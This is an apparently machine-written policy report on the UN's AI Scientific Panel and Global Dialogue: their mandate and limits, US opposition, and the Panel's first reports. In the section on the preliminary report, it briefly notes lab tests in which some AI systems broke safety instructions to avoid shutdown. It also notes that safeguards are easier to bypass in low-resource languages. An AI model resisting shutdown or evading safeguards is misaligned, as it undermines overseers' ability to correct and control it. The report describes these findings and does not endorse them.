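# The UN's AI governance bodies and the absence of US support

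## What are the UN's AI bodies, and what may they do?

The United Nations (UN) has two bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) has 40 experts who summarise existing research for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civic groups discuss how to govern AI. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, set up both in August 2025. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, let the founding text pass but later publicly opposed both bodies.

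Withdrawal here means the US government's refusal to support or join multilateral AI governance. The United States has not left the UN itself. A counterweight is anything that maintains shared evidence, agreement among states or restraint on AI developers without US government support. Shared evidence means that governments work from the same account of AI's capabilities and risks. Agreement means priorities or rules that governments have accepted together. Restraint means that a law, an inspector or outside pressure changes what a developer builds or releases. A body may do well at one of these and fail at the others, so it makes sense to judge them separately.

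### The proposals of 2024

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) developed the plan for a panel and a dialogue in its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had convened the group in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity.

The main complaint in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, was that most countries had no part in governing AI. The report counted which countries had joined each of seven international initiatives from outside the UN, including the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the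 United States had joined all seven. Another 118 countries had joined none: 48 in Africa, 44 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe.

The choice of sample pushes that number up. Two of the seven initiatives came from the G7 and the G20, groups that most countries cannot join. The Advisory Body also left out the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. The 118 countries had therefore missed the discussions that richer countries organised among themselves, but not every international discussion of AI.

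The Advisory Body made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff. The fund, the most expensive of these, would have collected money and donated resources to provide shared computing power, data sets and testing tools to countries that could not get them by other means. The members noted that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country.

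Guterres had also asked for advice on a new international agency for AI, but the group did not recommend one. The members concluded from their consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also doubted the popular comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, because nuclear energy depends on particular materials and governments control much of the supply. Governments have no similar control over something AI depends on, and military use of AI is likely to be cheap and easy to hide.

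The members left open the possibility of an agency and listed developments that could justify one later: AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence". They also conceded that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to appear. ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance* reported that Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and a member of the group, told reporters that an agency was unnecessary for now but that the group was not ruling one out for good. In the meantime, the scientific panel was to watch for new developments, and governments were to use the dialogue to tell each other about serious AI incidents.

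### The Global Digital Compact

Governments took up part of this. On 22 September 2024, days after the Advisory Body published its report, the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement of aims for the UN, with the Global Digital Compact (the Compact) as an annex. Diplomats had already spent many months on both texts, and the Advisory Body had briefed member states while it worked, so the Compact does not respond point by point to the final report.

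Its AI section is available from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, as *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. It commits states to four general aims: to assess where AI is heading, make their approaches to governing it compatible, help developing countries build and use it, and promote transparency, accountability and human oversight. It also contains two concrete decisions, to establish the Panel and to start the Dialogue. States left the terms of both to a later negotiation.

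None of this is legally binding. States promised to carry out the Compact while respecting "national policies and priorities", which lets each government decide how much it has to do.

The US government under President Joe Biden supported the Compact. On 7 October 2024, the US delegate said Washington was "proud to have supported" it, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024). But the delegate added that the Pact and its annexes created no new rights or obligations under international law, and that the UN should avoid duplicating existing work on AI. The United States flatly opposed a UN office for AI. US unease about UN bodies for AI therefore predates the Trump administration, although Biden's diplomats directed it at the office and did not block the Panel or the Dialogue. At the same meeting, China's delegate wanted the UN to do much more, calling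 for it to take a "leading role" in AI governance and for universally recognised rules and standards.

The General Assembly adopted the Pact and the Compact by consensus, meaning that no member state asked for a vote on the text. This does not prove that every state supported it. The record of the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024) shows that states disagreed over the Pact minutes before adopting it. Russia proposed an amendment on non-interference in domestic affairs, and the African Group moved to set the amendment aside. That motion went to a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's position. The United States and 142 other states voted for the motion, seven voted against, and 15, including China, abstained.

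A state that dislikes a consensus text can still dissociate itself by putting on record that it does not share the agreement or some part of it. Russia did this for both the Pact and the Compact. Its deputy foreign minister complained in *Statement by Deputy Foreign Minister of the Russian Federation Sergey Vershinin* that the Compact would help to put non-governmental bodies on an equal footing with governments in decisions about technology. Argentina also dissociated itself, and its foreign minister spoke of "a separate path", according to the Argentine Foreign Ministry. Chequeado's *Pact for the future* (2024) confirmed that the UN nevertheless counted Argentina among the states that had adopted the Pact. Venezuela rejected any paragraph that clashed with its foreign policy, naming two in the Pact and none in the Compact. Other states may have done the same in written statements.

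### The founding resolution

Governments needed another eleven months to settle the terms. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, the official timetable of the talks, lists a first consultation in January 2025, a first full draft in March and a fourth revision on 17 July. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the terms by consensus in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325 (the founding resolution).

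The Danish delegate, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus as "a strong signal to the world". Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, warned that the bloc had been flexible in the talks but still demanded help with building AI capacity. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, a press summary rather than an official record, which mentions no US remark on the AI text. The US delegation could have demanded a recorded vote on the AI resolution but did not. That same morning, it demanded one on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

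The Compact and the founding resolution together show what became of the Advisory Body's seven ideas.

| Proposal of September 2024 | What governments agreed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel with an annual report, quarterly digests and ad hoc reports on new risks | The Panel, with one summary report a year and optional thematic briefs | Survived, with fewer outputs |
| Policy dialogue twice a year, with voluntary sharing of AI incidents | The Dialogue, once a year for up to two days, with no mention of incidents | Survived, but weaker |
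| AI standards exchange | An appeal to standards organisations to work together | Dropped |
| Capacity development network | Promises of partnerships, and encouragement to UN agencies to help within their own budgets | Weakened |
| Global fund for AI | A request to the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options | Weakened to a study; no fund |
| Global AI data framework | A promise to cooperate on data sets | Dropped |
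| AI office in the Secretariat | A request for a proposal on a wider digital office; support for the Panel and the Dialogue from existing staff | Weakened |

Governments kept the discussion and summarising work but dropped most of the parts that needed money. In the October 2024 debate, Cuba defended the proposed fund and called for concrete proposals "without delay", while the European Union described a fund as only one option among several. The Secretary-General responded in July 2025 with a United Nations report that offered voluntary ways to finance AI capacity and took the fund proposal into account. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the aim was to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". Eight weeks later, governments adopted the founding resolution without a fund in it.

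### What the Panel may do

Paragraph 1 of the founding resolution sets up a Panel of 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The members elect up to three Vice-Chairs and two Co-Chairs, and the Co-Chairs must include one person from a developed country and one from a developing one. They may form working groups and consult outside experts informally.

The Panel's task is to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It therefore runs no tests of its own, and it has no right to see a company's unpublished results or unreleased models. This limits what it can contribute to shared evidence, especially on the newest systems, which developers know more about than anyone outside.

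The Panel produces one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when its members think them necessary. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula familiar from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the Advisory Body had named as a model. The Panel can, for example, report that the evidence for a safeguard is weak or compare what different policies have achieved, but it cannot tell governments which policy to adopt. The members present the report at the Dialogue, and up to twice a year the Co-Chairs also update the General Assembly and hear its views. These updates are the Panel's closest equivalent to the ad hoc warnings that the Advisory Body wanted. The resolution does not provide for governments to approve or amend the report, although negotiators disagreed over the Panel's independence.

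Paragraph 2 of the resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members to keep that information up to date after appointment. It requires only disclosure of these conflicts. The resolution does not bar employees of AI companies, and the only people it excludes because of their employer are UN system staff.

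Under paragraph 3, the Secretary-General runs an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly then appoints. Expertise comes first among the criteria, which also include an interdisciplinary perspective and a balance of regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, can together supply at most four of the 40 members. This keeps either country from dominating the Panel, but it also limits how many members can come from the places where the most advanced work happens.

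An American can serve on the Panel without the US government's support, as long as the General Assembly accepts the list, because governments do not hold the seats. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments nominate, but scientists can also be chosen through the open call.

### What the Dialogue may do

Paragraphs 4 to 8 cover the Dialogue, which is open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders". It meets for up to two days a year alongside an existing UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. The programme consists of a plenary meeting with a segment for senior government representatives, the presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions.

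The resolution lists seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity between countries, including access to high-performance computing
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI
- compatibility between different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

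Two days is very little time for a list like that. Much depends on the two Co-Chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The President of the General Assembly appoints them for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Because the summary is theirs, no government has to sign it or agree with it. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, an explainer from a digital rights organisation, accordingly describes the Dialogue as a discussion forum.

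Paragraph 8 of the founding resolution contains one exception. It requires the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These common understandings are the only text that the resolution requires governments to negotiate, so they are the main test of whether the bodies can produce agreement among states. However, they cover priorities rather than rules, and the resolution sets no procedure for reaching them and no consequence if governments fail.

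### Limits, money and the 2027 review

The preamble confines the resolution and both bodies to "the non-military domain". Diplomats tightened this limit late in the talks. The second revised draft from June, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), applied the phrase only to the commitments in the Compact. The United Nations' July draft extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the final text kept that change. The limit is hard to apply in practice because, as the Advisory Body had pointed out, civilian and military applications of general-purpose AI are not easy to separate, unlike those of aircraft or ships. For example, a Panel report on how well AI models find security holes in software would deal with a civilian subject of obvious military interest.

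Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has any power over developers. They cannot write binding rules, license a model, inspect a laboratory or investigate an accident. The Advisory Body had considered similar functions, listing them for an agency that it chose not to recommend. A developer may still change course because a Panel report embarrasses it or because a national regulator acts on one, but that would depend on the developer or the regulator, and nothing in the founding resolution ensures it.

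The terms of the two bodies include no new budget. When the General Assembly adopted the Compact, the Secretariat told member states that it could not estimate the bodies' cost until their terms were settled. Paragraph 10 of those terms asks the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates", and Global Partners Digital describes a joint secretariat of four existing UN offices, including the ITU and UNESCO. Paragraph 11 invites voluntary contributions from states, companies, foundations and other donors, for instance to pay for travel by participants from developing countries. Donors must make their contributions public, and AI companies may give money on the same terms as governments.

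The two bodies have no dedicated budget line that the US could block. But they draw on the general resources of the UN system, so any squeeze on those resources could leave them short, with no guaranteed income to cover the gap.

The resolution also leaves the future of both bodies open. The Dialogue is meant to be annual, but the resolution names host events for only two years: the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2026 and the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation in New York in 2027. Under paragraph 12, the General Assembly "may" decide whether to continue the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue during the high-level review of the Compact (the 2027 review).

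The resolution places that review in the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 and runs for a year. Some commentators date the review to May 2027, but the New York forum usually meets in May, so that date probably belongs to the second Dialogue. The order matters because the common understandings are meant to feed into the review, and governments will have at least the summer between the Dialogue and the review.

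The founding resolution sets no end date for either body, and the word "may" means the General Assembly could let the review pass without deciding anything. The Dialogue would then still have to meet every year but would have no named event to meet at, and the Panel would continue until its first members' three-year terms ended.

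## What does the United States object to, and how far has it withdrawn?

The United States had reservations about the Panel and the Dialogue from the start. Its delegation did not ask for a vote on the founding resolution in August 2025, but the US delegate spoke after the adoption. The remarks appear in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), though the UN's press summary mentions no American comment on AI.

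The US delegate thanked Costa Rica and Spain, which had led the talks, but rejected attempts by global bodies "to assert undue influence over AI governance". The United States would regard the Panel as a non-binding scientific process. It saw no need for governments to agree on common understandings, and thought negotiating them would make the Dialogue less open and frank. It also dissociated itself from the references to gender in paragraphs 1 and 3 and to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's development targets for 2030, in paragraph 4. Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution.

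In August 2025, the United States was willing to accept both bodies as long as the Panel had no binding authority and the Dialogue was limited to discussion. Within six months it had abandoned that position, although the terms of the two bodies had not changed.

### From reservations to open opposition

At a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the United Nations transcript. He also criticized "ideological fixations" on social equity, climate and "so-called existential risk". Kratsios did not mention the Panel or the Dialogue, but other speakers had proposed international regulation. Guterres asked for coherent global regulatory frameworks, and Panama's foreign minister wanted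 an international one for developing and deploying AI, according to *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, the United Nations' summary of the debate. Steidler's *Kratsios On AI*, published by the Lexington Institute, a US think tank, welcomed the speech as a firm message that the UN would not dictate American AI policy.

The United States broke openly with the UN on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly voted on appointing the 40 people Guterres had recommended for the Panel. The US demanded a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US delegate registered a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence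 Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. AP identified the delegate as Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission. Lovelace added that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies, and complained of "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

Few countries sided with the United States in the vote. Its allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China. Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea were among the countries that joined the European Union's statement of welcome. Ukraine also joined the statement, but abstained from the vote because of one expert nominated by Russia who, Ukraine's delegate said, had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a state-owned bank. Argentina had dissociated itself from the resolution but did not vote against the list.

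The 117 votes in favor are still weaker evidence of enthusiasm than they seem. Of the 193 member states, 72 cast no vote, and the summary does not explain why. Among the supporters, the United Kingdom urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements, and China wanted help with building AI capacity to be a "core issue" in the Panel's work. Mexico and Uruguay, which spoke for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote at all.

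Eight days later, Kratsios criticised the Dialogue by name. In a speech at an AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026), he included it among the international forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". The Dialogue had held only a launch meeting by then, and its first full session was more than four months away.

The United States softened its tone slightly in the summer. On 1 June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* reported that he also saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not yet decided how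 to cooperate on these issues. In July, the United States sent a working-level delegation to the Dialogue in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty.

President Donald Trump was much blunter at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and said that his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Kratsios returned to the Security Council the next day, just after the heads of leading AI companies had asked governments there for safeguards. He answered that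 worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure", ABC News reported in *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, a column for the news site Semafor, Gold (2026) called the White House and its allies "lonely" in wanting AI development to speed up without ground rules from governments.

Trump sounded more open to safeguards in the autumn, but not to international ones. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Neither remark retracted his officials' earlier statements about the Panel or the Dialogue.

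### How well the objections fit the founding resolution

American officials tend to run several complaints together. They hold up to very different degrees against the text that the General Assembly adopted.

US officials raise sovereignty in nearly every statement. Kratsios argued in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local", and that joining international efforts was pointless if they were symbolic and harmful if they took away a country's self-determination (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Amandeep Gill, the UN technology envoy, had already answered for the UN in September 2025 that regulation stays with sovereign states (NBC News, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). That accurately describes the founding resolution, and the US delegate had called the Panel non-binding on the day it was created.

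Lovelace's claim about the UN's mandate is harder to defend. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. But human rights are one of the Dialogue's seven themes, and Article 13 of the UN Charter requires the General Assembly to initiate studies that promote international cooperation in economic, social and other fields. The United States also led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, which the founding resolution cites in its preamble.

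The resolution also excludes military AI, the part of the subject closest to peace and security. Kratsios raised much the same objection in the Security Council, even though its main job is peace and security, so the mandate is unlikely to be Washington's main concern. A more reasonable version of the argument is that an organisation short of money should not take on new work. The United Kingdom, which supports the Panel, also regretted that governments had to adopt the resolution without knowing its full cost.

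US officials also warn that bureaucracy will slow innovation. These two bodies probably could not do that directly, since they cannot license a model or delay its release. Neither is a large bureaucracy. On the day of the adoption, the Secretariat estimated that some of the new activities would cost $60,000 to $100,000 a year from 2026. The estimate excluded travel and some of the meetings, so the total will be higher, but a regulator would cost many times the estimate. A government could still read a Panel report and pass a law that burdens American companies, but Kratsios says that AI governance belongs with sovereign states.

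Washington has a better case on strategic competition. Lovelace said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. The Panel itself would be hard to take over, because no country can have more than two members. China and the United States each have two, and China's are Song Haitao and Wang Jian. But Ukraine's complaint suggests that requiring members to serve in a personal capacity will not convince everyone that they are independent of their governments.

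The stronger evidence concerns the Dialogue. When the Assembly adopted the founding resolution, Russia called for action against "illegitimate unilateral measures" that hold back technology. In the Security Council debate a month later, China's vice foreign minister attacked the cutting of supply chains and "high fences around a small yard", a phrase that usually refers to US export controls on advanced chips. He then welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue. Access to high-performance computing is already one of the Dialogue's themes. US diplomats can expect other governments to use the meetings to criticise American chip policy, and any text negotiated there could include some of that criticism.

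The complaint about transparency is partly fair. The UN chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to AP. The founding resolution does not require the Secretary-General to explain why one candidate was selected over another. Governments then had to accept or reject the list as a whole.

The objection to the SDGs has the clearest basis in the text. Paragraph 4 says that the Dialogue should help AI contribute to the goals, and the United States regards the plan behind them as "soft global governance". But this objection has little to do with AI. The United States' *Explanation of vote* at a General Assembly committee on disarmament uses the same phrase and dissociates the country from parts of 16 draft resolutions because of wording on the SDGs, gender or the Pact for the Future. US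 diplomats had offered to replace "achieving SDGs" with "achieving global prosperity" in many of these texts. A similar edit to paragraph 4 would have removed one American complaint without changing the Dialogue's powers.

### Can discussion turn into rules?

Gill's reply deals with the bodies' current powers, so the best American answer to it is about what they might become. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

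This worry has some basis, because non-binding UN texts often lead to further texts. The Compact, for example, led to the resolution that founded the Panel and the Dialogue, and that resolution calls for the common understandings. None of these texts imposes a binding rule, but each gives diplomats agreed language to cite in the next negotiation, and regulators and courts can cite it too. The United States saw this early, since it singled out the common understandings in its August 2025 statement.

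Guterres has also made Gill's job harder, because American officials can fairly point out that the head of the UN wants more than a discussion forum. Tanner and colleagues report that he called in Geneva for a global governance system for AI. In September 2026 he asked for work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent oversight" in Xinhua's paraphrase.

Even so, Guterres cannot create such a system, and his term ends in December 2026. Only governments can agree on the common understandings, and any later treaty would bind the United States only if it consented. The drift that Washington fears would therefore be more like steady pressure than a legal obligation.

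The US government has yet to decide whether to take part in the 2027 consultations. If its diplomats attend, they can weaken the text or refuse to agree to it, but their presence will give the result more weight. If they stay away, they can dismiss the result, but China and others will have more say over the wording. The government postponed this decision in Geneva by sending junior officials and giving a speech.

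### What the withdrawal covers

The US government has withdrawn its political support from the two bodies, but Americans still sit on the Panel, including Vipin Kumar, a data mining researcher at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. The General Assembly appointed both over the US government's objection. At the same meeting, it appointed another American without a vote, Paul Hanna, who joined the unit that inspects the UN system. The United States also keeps its permanent seat on the Security Council.

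A separate decision in January 2026 went further. In *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations* (2026), a memorandum of 7 January, the White House listed 66 organisations that the country was to leave, 31 of them part of the UN. For the UN entities, this meant an end to participation or funding as far as the law allowed. Nothing on the list exists mainly to deal with AI, and neither the Panel nor the Dialogue appears on it. Nor does the ITU. But several of the organisations do some work on AI:

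- The UN trade and development body, UNCTAD, studies how AI affects developing countries.
- The United Nations University does research on AI policy.
- The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments outside the UN, has issued statements on AI and human rights.
- The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs helps to organise the New York forum beside which the Dialogue will meet in 2027.
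- The UN System Chief Executives Board oversees the working group on AI that the founding resolution names as a source of support for both bodies.

The list also includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the model for the AI Panel. Since the White House is leaving a scientific body that has run for decades, good reports alone are less likely to persuade it to support a new one. Separately, the United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO, one of the offices that support the Panel and the Dialogue. The withdrawal takes effect at the end of December 2026.

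US funding may matter more than US membership. When governments adopted the founding resolution, the Secretariat warned that its ability to carry out the resolution would depend on having enough cash, including voluntary contributions. At the same meeting, Cuba's delegate complained about a country that had long failed to pay its share of the regular budget, clearly meaning the United States. Washington can therefore weaken the two bodies by paying the UN late, without mentioning AI.

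### The cooperation Washington prefers

The administration is still willing to cooperate on AI, but it wants to choose its partners and use the cooperation to help sell American technology. In New Delhi, Kratsios offered other countries a programme of AI exports, backed by US development and export finance agencies and a new World Bank fund. He also announced a "Tech Prosperity Corps", which would place technical volunteers in countries that buy American systems. These offers address the Group of 77's complaint at the UN that developing countries lack computing power and skills. The UN has no fund for this, while the United States can offer finance, mainly for buying American products.

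Pax Silica is the main group of this kind. The State Department launched it with a non-binding declaration in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Helberg told the summit that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He also promoted what he called "innovation sovereignty" over each country trying to build everything itself.

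Two of the new members, Costa Rica and El Salvador, evidently saw no need to choose between Washington's group and the UN. Costa Rica had helped lead the negotiations on the founding resolution, and El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva a few days after the summit. Pax Silica's work also differs from the UN's. It deals with chips, minerals and shipping, and does not assess the risks of AI models or limit what developers may release.

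The US talks with China are closer to the UN's subject. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China's commerce ministry confirmed that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI. On the day of the ministry's statement, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

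It is less certain what the two governments agreed. By October, the Center on International Cooperation was describing "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". Brookings' notice for a November event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), describes both countries as "moving forward" with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel. This suggests an agreement in principle, but it remains unclear which incidents would trigger a notification, how quickly it would have to arrive, and whether either side has used the channel. The Advisory Body had proposed something similar for the Dialogue, that governments tell each other about serious AI incidents, but governments left it out. The United States appears willing to share such information with China, its main rival, but not in a meeting of 193 states.

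At home, the administration relies on voluntary promises from companies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and ruled out compulsory licensing. On 29 September, a week after his speech to the General Assembly, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls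 are due by 31 January 2027.

If the companies keep these promises, the accord will put auditors inside the leading American developers, which neither UN body has the power to do. But the promises are voluntary, so a company can abandon them, and other governments have no part in setting the standards or checking the results.

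## What did the bodies achieve in their first year?

The Panel had less than five months between its appointment in February 2026 and the first Dialogue in July. The UN had held an open call for candidates from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The 40 members are 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Eight members are African nationals, whereas Africa was largely absent from the initiatives that the Advisory Body had counted.

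The members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as Co-Chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026. Bengio is a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and has become prominent for warning about the dangers of advanced AI. Ressa is a journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize and campaigns against disinformation. The Panel went on to write at length about both subjects.

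### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, about four months after that meeting. The members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa told reporters that the writing took about a month and a half and that the figures ran only to May. A full report is to follow in 2027.

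The preliminary report covers seven domains: the science of AI; its uses in research, health, education and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and the management and governance of AI.

The Panel mainly warned that AI is improving faster than anyone can test or control it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The Panel also cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

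The Panel's findings on language are less familiar. More than 7,000 languages are in use, but developers train and optimise their models for only a small fraction of them. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Panel estimated that over 1,000 languages already have the data and social foundations for proper inclusion.

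The evidence on jobs conflicts. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel read this as a sign that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the US figure covers only young workers, so the two findings are less comparable than they appear. Elsewhere in the report, the Panel concedes that research does not yet support a clear conclusion about AI's effect on the labour market.

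The Panel's work was hasty in places. For example, it repeats, citing UNCTAD, that 118 countries are not engaged in major discussions of AI governance. This is evidently the Advisory Body's 2024 count, but the Panel does not mention how narrow the sample was.

The Panel says governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but if they wait until it is conclusive, they may miss their chance to prevent harm. The Panel took the idea from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a separate assessment that Bengio also led. The dilemma explains why the Panel published a hurried report in July instead of waiting a year for a better one.

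### Facts without recommendations

At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio answered that recommendations were not the Panel's job and that making them would politicise its work. Ressa said this restraint made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". She also called its contents "the minimum we all agree on".

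The members did not always follow this rule. They wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and argued against a total ban on minors using generative AI. They suggested that the global fund for AI, which governments had declined to create, "may help". They also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. These are mild remarks in a long document, and other scientific assessments contain similar ones. But a US official who worries that UN discussions will lead to UN governance could quote the remark about the platform.

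The Panel has since issued two thematic briefs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first on 21 September. That brief drew lessons about human control from a security incident involving AI agents that summer. The second dealt with capacity-building, as China had wanted. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which listed the brief on 20 November, the Panel found that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models. Applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. The Panel also found that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, and that countries can use test sets developed with native speakers to check how well a system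 works for their own people.

Neither subject was among the July report's examples of future briefs, which included the environment, child safety and financial markets. The Panel can evidently change its plans when something more urgent comes up. In practice, the September brief did much the same job as the ad hoc reports the Advisory Body had proposed.

### How independent is the Panel?

Governments argued about the Panel's independence long before it had any members. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks, describes the dispute in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence, and they got most of what they wanted.

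The two groups agreed more readily on keeping technology companies and UN offices at a distance. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for mandates and a shrinking pool of donations, so governments wanted them to provide logistical help and stay out of the science. Governments were also unwilling to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Gill heads, but that office still coordinates it.

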